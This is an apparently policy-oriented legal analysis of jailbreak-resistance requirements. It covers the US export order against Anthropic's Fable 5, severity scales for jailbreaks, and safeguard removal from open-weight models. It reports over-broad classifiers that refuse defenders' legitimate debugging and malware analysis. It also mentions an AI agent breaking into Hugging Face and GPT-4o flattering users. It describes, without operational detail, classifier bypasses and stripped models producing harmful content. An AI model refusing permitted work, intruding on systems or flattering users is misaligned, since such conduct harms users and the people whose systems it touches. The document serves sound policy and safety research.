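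The public evidence favours Anthropic's account of how severe the bypass was. Anthropic named the models it had compared, and an outsider who had read the report agreed with the company's conclusion, although Anthropic had chosen her. Officials described a grave threat but did not show anything Fable had produced that other models could not.

But the comparison with weaker models doesn't fully answer the officials' concern. One told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because they were less capable than Mythos. On that view, the threat depended on what the model could do without its safeguards, and the harmless flaws in Amazon's report were a warning that those safeguards could fail. If three words could get a minor request past a filter, somebody might find a few more that would get a serious one through. Anthropic replied that the minor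 request had been borderline and that the technique had exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos. Trying the same technique on requests that only Mythos could fulfil would have been the quickest way to settle the disagreement.

The parties also disagree about how Anthropic responded. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that nothing would have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and fixed the problem or paused access. Asking for a fix was reasonable, since the company produced one within three weeks, but demanding that it withdraw the model within 90 minutes without explaining the threat was much less reasonable.

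Some people suspected the government had other motives. In February, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to loosen contract terms that barred their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company was challenging that label in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had worked for the administration, said he could not tell whether the order targeted Anthropic in particular or reflected extreme caution about national security, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*.

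### An export law applied to a chatbot

Export controls limit what American companies may send abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces them through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover technical information as well as goods. If an engineer in Texas shows controlled blueprints to a Brazilian colleague, the law may treat this as an export to Brazil, known as a "deemed export".

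The bureau normally has to announce a new rule and invite comments. It can act faster by sending one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately. It had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the Anthropic letter the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that Commerce controlled both the models and the act of providing access to them, which left cloud-computing companies unsure of their position.

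Lutnick based the order on two provisions. The first concerns exports for use by military intelligence in specified countries, including China and Russia, and a Reuters report in the Miami Herald confirms that he cited the fear of such users. The second lets the government place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The order covered foreigners of every nationality, so a Danish hospital checking its own software needed the same licence as a Russian intelligence agency. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the first provision an odd basis for an order with that scope.

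It is also doubtful that a conversation with a chatbot is an export. When someone in Copenhagen uses Fable, they exchange text with a model that stays on a server, and they never see its weights, the numbers that make it work. The bureau wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been largely unnecessary if the controls already covered it.

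Commerce's best reply may be that access can give away the technology gradually through distillation, in which a rival company sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the Harvard essay points to a close parallel in the existing rules. Programmers can laboriously work out a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner that version as a deemed export.

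Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers another theory, that a model's answer could itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a cyberweapon. This theory would fit a jailbreak much better, because it concerns what the model produces. However, Lutnick's letter named the two models and no particular outputs. To justify banning all foreign access on this theory, Commerce would also need to show that Fable's filters were inadequate, which was the point in dispute.

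Even if the order was lawful, nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse a jailbreak. The order barred a foreign engineer at Anthropic from helping to repair the filter, while allowing an American criminal to use Fable. American criminals lost access only because Anthropic chose to shut out everyone.

The critic Phillips-Robins argued in Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* that export laws are "not a roving license to ban unsafe products", and that the administration should ask Congress for a law if it fears dangerous models. In a letter to Lutnick dated 18 June, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), members of Congress raised concerns that the action seemed to be a significant new use of export controls, with consequences for the whole industry. Five days later, the company Legion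 Legaltech sued the government, arguing among other things that the models and their answers were informational materials, which some laws protect from such restrictions.

Commerce withdrew the controls a week after the lawsuit. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House committee that no other agencies had formally reviewed the order beforehand and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Commerce can therefore issue a similar order largely on its own, unless a court or Congress limits that power.

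### What the government asked for and what it accepted

Officials gave different conditions for Fable's return. Sacks said the government would lift the controls once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. The official who spoke of strengthening the government's defences had set a condition that Anthropic could not meet with any patch. Others complained that Anthropic had disregarded the president's recent executive order on AI by releasing Fable without explicit approval, even though the order was voluntary.

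The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* suggested that officials were demanding a model that nobody could jailbreak. No developer could have met that demand, for the reasons given in the discussion of tests and impossibility arguments. Anthropic read the order similarly and warned that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, new releases would essentially stop across the industry. But Sacks publicly asked for one reported fault to be fixed, a far more modest request. Since the letter gave no details of the security concern, Anthropic had no written standard to meet.

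In an open letter to Lutnick, more than a hundred security experts called on the government to withdraw the order and re-examine the analysis behind it. Moussouris, who signed the letter, argued that defence improves when defenders find the same bugs as attackers and fix them faster. The experts needed to show only that defenders lost more from the shutdown than attackers did, not that Fable's safeguards were perfect. Weaker models could find the same flaws, which supported the experts' case.

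Commerce eventually accepted a safeguard that was well short of perfect. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the model may still provide information in a very small fraction of cases, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. It also says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought that about the old safeguards, the department's experts had a much higher opinion of Fable than the order implied.

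The 99% figure measures how well Anthropic fixed one known fault. It does not measure how hard another would be to find, or how often the classifier catches a reworded version of the same technique. It is not comparable with the Chinese pass mark of 95%, which covers hundreds of different questions, or with AISI's hours of expert work.

Lutnick attributed the decision to the bureau's new evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export control, diversion means a restricted item reaches someone who should not have it. Other developers can't tell from this how many jailbreaks, or what kind, Commerce would tolerate in their models.

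When Fable returned, Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks, assign staff to joint research and provide computing power for government tests. It presented these as its own commitments, although it was in a weak bargaining position at the time.

### The safety margin and who pays for it

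The dispute over how serious the bypass was depends partly on the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that Anthropic's classifiers block as a precaution. To see why this helps against jailbreaks, suppose every request has a true danger rating from 0 to 100, and serious harm begins at 70. The classifier estimates the rating and blocks anything it puts at 40 or higher, so the safety margin runs from 40 to 70. Now suppose somebody finds a disguise that makes any request look 20 points safer. A request rated 50 looks like a 30 and gets an answer, but a request rated 75 looks like a 55 and is still blocked. The disguise therefore works only for requests rated below 60, none of which is seriously harmful. If the classifier blocked only requests it put at 70 or higher, the same disguise would release everything rated below 90, including seriously harmful requests.

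This protection inconveniences honest users, because the classifier also blocks every undisguised request between 40 and 70. Anthropic says it knew users would find Fable's larger margin frustrating, and by the time of the order many had complained that the safeguards were too broad.

According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique only got requests in the margin past the safeguards. Officials treated this as a failure of the safeguards, whereas Anthropic considered it the kind of failure that the margin exists to absorb. If a government insists that nothing in the margin may get through, the margin can no longer absorb failures, and the developer needs a second margin to protect the first. In the example, a classifier that had to stop a disguised request rated 50 would need to lower its line from 40 to 30, and would then also block honest requests rated between 30 and 40.

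Anthropic could train the classifier to recognise the particular disguise, which is better than only moving its threshold. Even so, the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, as The Stack's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* also reported. Readers know how well the repair works against one technique, but the company's announcement does not give a rate for the extra false refusals, so they cannot tell how much ordinary work it interrupts.

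People who defend computer systems are especially likely to trigger the filters. Anthropic intends Fable to block penetration testing, in which professionals break into a client's systems with permission, until it has better ways to identify trustworthy users. Fable also blocks many lower-risk tasks, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, as part of its safety margin. Anthropic means to allow debugging, so it is an error when the classifier blocks a defender's debugging request.

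Blocked requests go to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, so defenders may get a worse answer and cannot always tell what it missed. After Fable's return, Moussouris criticised "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders" and waste computing power. She pointed out that a bug does not disappear because a model's guardrails make it harder to find. Her argument is strongest for flaws that attackers can find with other tools, since blocking requests about those flaws slows only Fable's users. It is weaker for flaws that only Mythos could find, because the filters may give software companies time to fix them before attackers can exploit them.

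Large organisations can sometimes avoid the problem by joining Project Glasswing and using Mythos 5. A small security firm, or a volunteer who maintains free software, is less likely to be admitted. Better checks on who users are would let Anthropic reduce the margin for these users without reducing it for everyone.

### How Anthropic would grade a jailbreak

In June, there was no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. When Fable returned, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had started developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The partner whose report had led to the shutdown was therefore helping to decide how such reports would be rated.

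A grader gives the jailbreak a mark on each of four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools that are already available. The top mark is 4, for results that match or greatly speed up the work of an expert and could have severe consequences.
- Breadth is how many targets or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single software flaw scores zero.
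- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with AI models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. It scores full marks if it is public and zero if it took months of specialist work or a trusted finder keeps it secret.

The grader adds the four marks, and the total determines which of five levels the jailbreak gets: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high or critical (CJS-4). However, a jailbreak with no capability gain is informational whatever its other marks would have been. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

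Graders may raise the level this calculation gives, but never lower it. They may raise it if they think the marks understate the danger, for instance because the jailbreak has exposed a serious, previously unknown flaw in widely used software, no quick fix exists, or the jailbreak could be combined with another. A company therefore cannot calculate an embarrassing level and then justify a lower one, although it can still be lenient when it awards the original marks.

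*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples of jailbreak severity ratings. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is rated critical, while a harmless demonstration of a common database attack, copied from tutorials, is rated informational.

Anthropic's Log4Shell example, described earlier, shows how the marks combine. The flaw let outsiders run their own code on other people's servers. Suppose a jailbreak had made a model find it in December 2021, before any other tool could. With some invented marks, a grader might give 4 for capability gain, 0 for breadth because the technique found only this flaw, 2 for ease of weaponisation and 0 for discoverability because the finder kept it secret:

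4 + 0 + 2 + 0 = 6

If the finder had posted the technique online, it would have scored full marks for discoverability and its total would have risen. The grader could also have raised the final level, because Log4Shell was the kind of hidden, serious flaw for which Anthropic allows an increase.

If the same jailbreak makes a present-day model find Log4Shell, the capability gain is zero, so the grader stops at CJS-0. Without that rule, the grader would still give the jailbreak points for being easy to use and publicly known, even though it gave an attacker nothing new.

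This is a sensible way to measure added harm, but it makes a company's safeguard failures count for less when a competitor's safeguards are weak. If a competitor releases an equally capable model with weak filters, the measured harm of many Fable jailbreaks falls to zero because attackers can get the same help from the competitor's model.

The rule about capability gain also makes the result depend heavily on that one mark. Amazon's technique was short, easy and probably usable on many programs, so it might have scored highly on the other three axes. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could do everything in the report, the capability gain was zero and the jailbreak was informational. But if Fable had gone even slightly further than those models, the other marks would have counted in full and the result could have been several levels higher. Officials and Anthropic could therefore agree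 on the scale and still rate the same report very differently.

Anthropic promises to start introducing temporary protections against the worst jailbreaks, such as one that criminals are already using to damage power grids or banks, as soon as it confirms the severity. It called the severity scale an early draft and asked for criticism. The Frontier Model Forum's industry-wide proposal followed in November.

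### CNAS's alternative

CNAS published its own four axes on 26 June, while Fable was still offline. They overlap a good deal with Anthropic's.

| What the grader considers | Anthropic's axis | CNAS's axis |
|---|---|---|
| How much danger the answers add | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many requests it works on | Breadth | Universality |
| How easily others can get or repeat it | Discoverability, ease of weaponisation | Diffusion |
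| Whether it survives longer, more complex use | None | Depth |

Depth is the most useful addition. It separates a jailbreak that works for one question and answer from one that lasts through a conversation, or through a long task the model carries out as an agent. A criminal who gets one paragraph about a network still has most of the work to do, while one who can direct an agent for several hours may have very little left. Anthropic's scale would capture some of this under ease of weaponisation, but only indirectly.

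CNAS's axes also apply to any kind of dangerous content, while Anthropic's draft covers only cybersecurity. CNAS counts a jailbreak as more universal if it works in several unrelated areas. But CNAS provides no scores and no formula for combining the axes, so two officials could both apply them correctly and still disagree about how severe a jailbreak is.

The larger difference is who grades the jailbreaks. Anthropic designed its scale mainly for developers to use and share with governments. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, to receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on models from different companies and then assess the risk. Depending on that assessment, the government could ask for a patch, restrict access to verified users or, in the most serious cases, cut off public access.

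In June, this process would have required officials to check whether GPT-5.5 could do the same as Fable before they ordered a shutdown. The check could have been quick, because Anthropic says it had already confirmed on the day of the order that GPT-5.5 could. A government facing a real emergency would still need a way to act before finishing its tests, and CNAS does not say how long such a temporary measure should last.

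CNAS also recommends that the two agencies meet monthly with the developers to track whether attackers or defenders are ahead. The meetings would require few resources, and officials would have learned from them beforehand that every leading model has narrow jailbreaks.

### What federal law now requires

No federal statute requires a general-purpose model to resist jailbreaks. The closest thing to a national policy is President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 on AI innovation and security. It invites developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and explicitly rules out mandatory licensing or approval. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the export order, issued ten days later, imposed the approval requirement the president had ruled out, with less process than the voluntary arrangement.

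Officials have since completed the testing framework that the executive order called for but have not published it. In November the administration was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Developers outside the process therefore can't find out whether the government tests safeguards as well as capabilities, or how much resistance to manipulation it expects.

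Developers have good reason to take part anyway. Around the time Fable returned, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 organisations approved by the White House. The list was not public, and nobody could apply to join it. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result an emerging licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. A person familiar with the Fable dispute told Axios that companies would not "screw with the White House".

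Anthropic does not object to the government having the power to block a model. A few days before the order, Amodei argued in an essay that the government should be able to do so if outside assessment found the risks unacceptable, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. In its statement on the shutdown, Anthropic repeated that it wanted a process set out in statute and based on technical facts. The administration has in effect used this power without the safeguards Amodei wanted.

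Three proposals in Congress would put that power into law, but none had passed by 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

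None of these three provisions sets a level of resistance to jailbreaks. But a regulator applying any of them could hardly judge whether a model like Fable was dangerous without testing its safeguards, since Fable without safeguards is Mythos. The MONITOR Act would require that judgement before release, when a delay would disrupt users less than a sudden shutdown later. The liability rule in the SAFE AI draft seems better suited to cases where an agent breaks into a system on its own than to cases where a user deliberately tricks a model into helping.

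States have gone further than Congress in passing laws, but they have not set a robustness standard either. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

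## Models that anyone can download and modify

Anthropic could shut down Fable 5 within hours because users had no copy of the model. The developer of an open-weight model loses that option once it publishes the weights, and others may soon remove the model's refusals. In May 2026, Financial Times journalists removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, using publicly available software and no specialist hardware.

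### The Financial Times test

The newspaper worked with Alice, an AI safety group, to test models stripped of their original safeguards with requests about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), The Irish Times' reprint of the article, reports that an altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about spreading a toxic gas through a crowded indoor space. It also wrote stories describing child sexual abuse and code to steal credit card details. The altered Llama answered questions about a poison that the original had refused to discuss.

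The journalists did not report an attack success rate, the number of requests they made or any expert check of the answers. Their test is good evidence that the refusals were gone, but weaker evidence that the answers would help a poisoner. The abusive stories, however, are harmful regardless of accuracy.

None of the companies disputed the result. Google called the problem "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and said it evaluates its own rigorously before launch. GitHub, which hosts the software, said it bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks but allows source code with educational value. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said it assesses what its open models can do and withholds any that pose a "catastrophic" risk it can't sufficiently mitigate. If that person's account is right, Meta's main protection is deciding which models to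 release, and its models' refusals matter much less.

Most people who want an altered model can download one instead of making it. The software's creator told the Financial Times that people had used it to produce more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July the site hosted more than 6,500 models with labels indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. Many downloaders are probably hobbyists who dislike refusals. The creator says that removing a model's refusals just turns it into "an answering machine".

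### Why a hosted service's safeguards do not carry over

A hosted service's account checks, filters, monitoring and bans work because every request passes through the company's computers. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users who run a model on their own machines can leave out any filter the developer publishes alongside it, because the filter is a separate program. The developer also doesn't see these users' requests, so it can't monitor or ban them.

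A downloaded model keeps its refusal training, because that training is part of the weights, but users can change the weights. Some weaken the refusals without meaning to. For example, a law firm that retrains a model on its own contracts may also make it more willing to answer harmful requests.

Repairs to an open-weight model don't reach everyone who uses it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users and encourage self-harm, and everyone went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could publish a safer version, but anyone who preferred the old one could keep it.

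FAR.AI's estimates of what a jailbreak costs are of little use for assessing open-weight models, because an attacker who can modify the model to remove its refusals doesn't need to search for wording that gets past them.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Developers of open-weight models can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing the relevant documents from its training data. If the bookshop's chatbot had never read the last chapter of the detective novel, it could only guess who the murderer was, even if customers reworded their questions or modified the chatbot so that it never refused.

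The best-known test is reported in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main training data. A gentler version used a classifier to check some of those documents and restore those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

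The team then tried to teach the missing biology to the filtered models. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, where each step adjusts the weights after a small batch of examples. Safeguards added after training had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Retraining on harmless encyclopedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid one of the leading alternatives to filtering.

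Ten thousand steps of retraining is still a small obstacle for anyone with suitable data. The retraining text amounted to about 0.06% of the models' original training text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing cost of one such attack at about $50. O'Brien and colleagues expect collecting the data to be harder than the retraining, because good material could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require experts. Their own data, a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous information, came from a project that had cost more than $200,000.

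Maiwald and colleagues, a team that includes AISI researchers, tested the same defence on models that work with proteins instead of language. Scientists use these models to predict, for instance, how a mutation will affect a protein. After the team left viral proteins out of the training data, the largest model became worse at such predictions for viral proteins but stayed about as good for other proteins. Retraining on the missing proteins restored its performance for $47 to $79 of computing. The cost rose with the size of the model, so the defence may be stronger in larger ones.

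Filtering has other limits besides cost. A model that never learned a fact can still use it if the user supplies it, just as our chatbot could discuss the murderer with a customer who pasted in the last chapter. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models did well on biology questions when the answer was in an accompanying passage. Another safeguard blocked this, but no defence they tried withstood retraining and supplied passages together. (Someone who already has the right passage may not need much help from a model.)

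The method also works best against harms that depend on precise facts from a small part of the training data. Filtering out toxic text has not reliably produced models that stay polite after tampering, because a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive. Cyberattacks are also difficult to prevent this way, because a model has to understand how software fails in order to repair it. Even for dangerous science, the details of the filter matter, and Casper and colleagues cite a study in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss.

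### Suppressing or removing a capability

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) adds a step to filtering. Glarou and Jaggi used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed medical documents from the training data. Once every 50 training steps, they used some of the removed documents to adjust the weights so that the model would get worse at predicting medical text.

Glarou and Jaggi measured how much medical text an attacker would need before the model predicted such text as well as a model trained on all the data. For a model of about a billion parameters, filtering alone raised the requirement to 100,000 tokens, while filtering with suppression raised it to 2.09 million, more than 20 times as much. The advantage was only threefold in their smallest model, which is encouraging for protecting larger ones. But 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the original training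 text, so an attacker who could train on the first amount could probably train on the second. These figures are not comparable with O'Brien's 300 million, because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well models predicted text, while O'Brien's team measured how well they answered questions.

Developers often discover a dangerous ability only in final testing, so it would be more convenient to remove it from the finished model. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, tried this at the AI company Reflection, using geography, film directors and the programming language Perl. Two of their models refused all 159 questions about places. But when the researchers offered possible answers one at a time and asked "yes or no", the models picked the right answer in about 91% of the cases where it was among the options. An unaltered model did so in 96%, so the altered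 models had lost very little of the knowledge.

Removing a model's skill at Perl was no easier. Five edits removed it without much damage to other abilities, but the models recovered at least half of the lost skill after seeing eight examples. Proud and Fram conclude that removal after training "cannot carry an open-weight safety case on its own today". Filtering data before training is clearly better, but it would need to raise an attacker's costs much further to stop a well-funded group.

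### How EU rules treat an open release

The EU's ban on nudification makes some allowance for developers who cannot control what they have published. Under Recital 12 of the regulation, the way a model was released affects which fixes are reasonable, and the example given is "open-source releases". The recital suggests that providers who keep "effective control" of a system, for instance through a website, use methods for tracking and reporting misuse.

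The ban also exempts a general system if users can produce the prohibited images only after significant technical modification. It is unclear whether this phrase covers a change that is quick to make but far-reaching, like the one in the Financial Times test. If "significant" refers to the effect on the model, the original developer has a good defence. If it refers to the user's effort, the defence weakens as the software for modifying models improves, and a model could fall under the ban although its developer had done nothing new. The first reading gives developers more certainty but little reason to make tampering harder.

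The Code of Practice for the most capable models is stricter on this point because it lists retraining among the attacks that safeguards should withstand. The AI Act excuses developers of open-source models from some paperwork, but not if the model carries systemic risk.

A developer could still satisfy the Code with weak safeguards if the model would not be dangerous without them. OpenAI tested for this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025 by retraining the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as a malicious user might. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that the retrained model still performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" level of biological risk. This is a much better test for an open-weight model than counting refusals, since a serious attacker will use a version that never refuses.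 Passing it gives less reassurance as models improve, because a newer model may fail.

### Whether a strict requirement would be a ban

A law that required safeguards to survive any modification would ban the open release of any model that can produce the prohibited content. Casper and colleagues point out that enough retraining on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. A developer could comply only by keeping the weights private.

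Legislators could instead set a minimum cost for undoing the safeguards, say $1,000. O'Brien's filtered models would fall short if the law counted only the cost of computing, but would probably pass if it also counted the cost of collecting the data. A minimum cost also protects the public only until somebody pays it. Once that person posts the altered model online, anyone can download it without paying that cost, and the developer cannot repair the downloaded copies.

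A requirement based on what a model can do without safeguards would still allow most open releases. A small model that summarises documents could stay available even if users could easily remove its refusals. The requirement would effectively ban only models that are dangerous without safeguards, and in cybersecurity such models may already be in circulation.

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It held back the weights for two weeks so that vetted security partners could test the model (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*), then published them under a permissive licence. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's analysis of the model (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), reports that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same attacks never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. In another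 test, GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected partners. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and would gain from limits on open models, although it acknowledges that GLM-5.3 can also help defenders.

### The dispute over open release

The best argument for restricting such models is that publication is irreversible. A company that keeps a model private for too long can still release it, but it cannot recall a dangerous model that it released too early. The gap between closed and open models is also shrinking. AISI estimated in July that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found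 its overall abilities similar to those of a model OpenAI had released six months earlier. Even if a company spends heavily to make its closed model resist jailbreaks, criminals may be able to download a similar model without any safeguards within half a year.

Supporters of open models argue that a few companies should not control a technology that everyone else depends on. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants America to develop more open models, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei favours more caution, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report.

 

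Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute told the magazine that the clearest reason for open models is to prevent a mass concentration of power. The NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, noted that users can run an open model without sharing their data with anyone, which matters to a hospital with patient records. Open models also help research on safeguards. Karne tested refusals on an open-weight model, and Proud and Fram could not have edited a closed one.

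Refusals can also hinder defenders. After an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, the platform's staff asked commercial American models to analyse the malicious code, but the models refused some of the requests. Hall reports in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that the staff turned to a Chinese open-weight model instead. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that he doubted restrictions on American developers would keep capable models from malicious users elsewhere. If only Western companies had to withhold their weights, their customers might switch to Chinese models, as many already have.

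A government could still restrict distribution. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that most people get open models from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on rented servers, and that a US ban could cover both. It concedes that the ban could not reach offshore companies without international cooperation, particularly with China. Hugging Face's record suggests that enforcement would be inconsistent. In October it removed a version of GLM-5.3 advertised for offensive hacking, but Stokel-Walker found similar models still available in November.

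There is little evidence of actual harm so far. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who observed that more than a month after the model's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for a ban. It does so only slightly, because a month is a short time and victims of cyberattacks can rarely tell which model the attacker used.

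Delaying the release of the most capable models seems easier to justify than banning it. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* proposes a tiered approach to release decisions, based on a model's capabilities and the protection available at the time. Developers and governments would first have to agree on the tiers, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no common standard for when or how to release advanced models openly. A delay also helps more against some dangers than others. Six months may be enough to repair many software flaws, but not to develop and distribute a vaccine against a new pathogen. The developer of a model that could help someone make a pathogen would therefore need to keep that knowledge out of its weights or keep the weights private.

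## What the cases imply for a written requirement

Legislators who want a hosted model's refusals to withstand manipulation can learn from five kinds of rule. One important difference is how much a company can know in advance about whether it complies. A Chinese provider can check before launch whether its chatbot passes the refusal test, while OpenAI may not learn whether ChatGPT's safeguards were good enough for Adam Raine until a jury decides.

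### Five kinds of rule

| | EU nudification ban | EU Code of Practice | China's refusal test | US lawsuits over deaths | US order on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of rule | Qualified duty of result | Duty of process | Fixed score | Liability after harm | Emergency order |
| Harm covered | Intimate images without consent; child sexual abuse material | Mainly weapons, cyberattacks, mass manipulation and loss of control | Mainly political content and discrimination | Death or injury | Threats to national security |
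| Attacker assumed | Users who get around safeguards in foreseeable ways, without significant technical modification | The people in the developer's own risk scenarios | None | Users whose misuse the company could foresee | Foreign nationals |
| Measure | Whether safeguards are reasonable and adequate | Evidence from tests with the best known attacks | Share of questions refused | Consumer expectations, or risks against benefits | None published |
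| Threshold | "Reliably prevent", with no number | The risk the developer has defined as acceptable | At least 95% of one set and at most 5% of another | A jury's judgement | None published |
| Who tests | The provider; authorities can check | The developer and usually outside evaluators | The provider or an agency it hires | Experts for each side | Amazon, then CAISI |
| When | Before sale and while on sale | Before release and after important changes | Before launch | After someone is hurt | Within days of release |
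| After a failure | Fine of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover | More safeguards or no release; fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaking the Act | An explanation to the authorities, who decide whether to accept it | Damages | Loss of access |

The EU ban imposes a duty of result, because the provider has to prevent certain images. Lawmakers qualified that duty, so a provider with reasonable and adequate safeguards is not in breach every time somebody gets past them. The Code imposes a duty of process, so whether a developer keeps its promises depends on whether it completes the required steps, not on whether someone jailbreaks its model.

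A fixed score is easy to check and treats every company alike, but companies can train their models for the test. Liability needs no regulator, and a jury can consider details that no drafter foresaw, but somebody has to be hurt first. An essay in Lawfare therefore gives tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, an important but subsidiary role. The essay tentatively favours administrative regulation if only one can be chosen, but predicts that tort law will help fill the gap until such regulation exists. The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan also expects tort law to govern the release of AI models for now, and offers a qualified defence of using negligence liability to do so.

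An emergency order is the fastest of the five, but the June order gave other developers no standard to follow.

None of these rules sets a required level of resistance in hours of expert work or in dollars, the units AISI and FAR.AI use. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard comes closer, but it is still a proposal.

### One jailbreak under all five

Suppose a user finds a wording that makes Heron, the invented model from the discussion of the Code, describe how to exploit one old software flaw. The wording works only for that request, and only once in twenty tries. Two weaker models give the same description to anyone who asks.

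Under the Code, Heron's developer would check whether the jailbreak undermines its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. It probably doesn't, because an attacker gains almost nothing. The developer would record the jailbreak and carry on.

China's refusal test would miss this wording because the question bank contains plain questions and need not cover software flaws. Even if a provider added such wordings to its bank, the model could still pass if they worked one time in twenty, since the pass mark is 95%. The 2023 measures are stricter. If the content were illegal in China, they would require the provider to stop the output and retrain the model once it discovered the problem, however rarely the wording worked.

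An American court would not act until someone was hurt. Suppose a criminal uses the description to shut down a clinic's computers, and a patient dies. The 5% success rate would hardly help Heron's developer, because the wording worked in this case. The two weaker models might help it a great deal, because a jury that believed the criminal would have got the same description elsewhere could find that Heron did not cause the death.

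The Commerce Department faced similar facts in June, when it first cut off foreign users and later accepted a patch. A developer in Heron's position could therefore expect either response.

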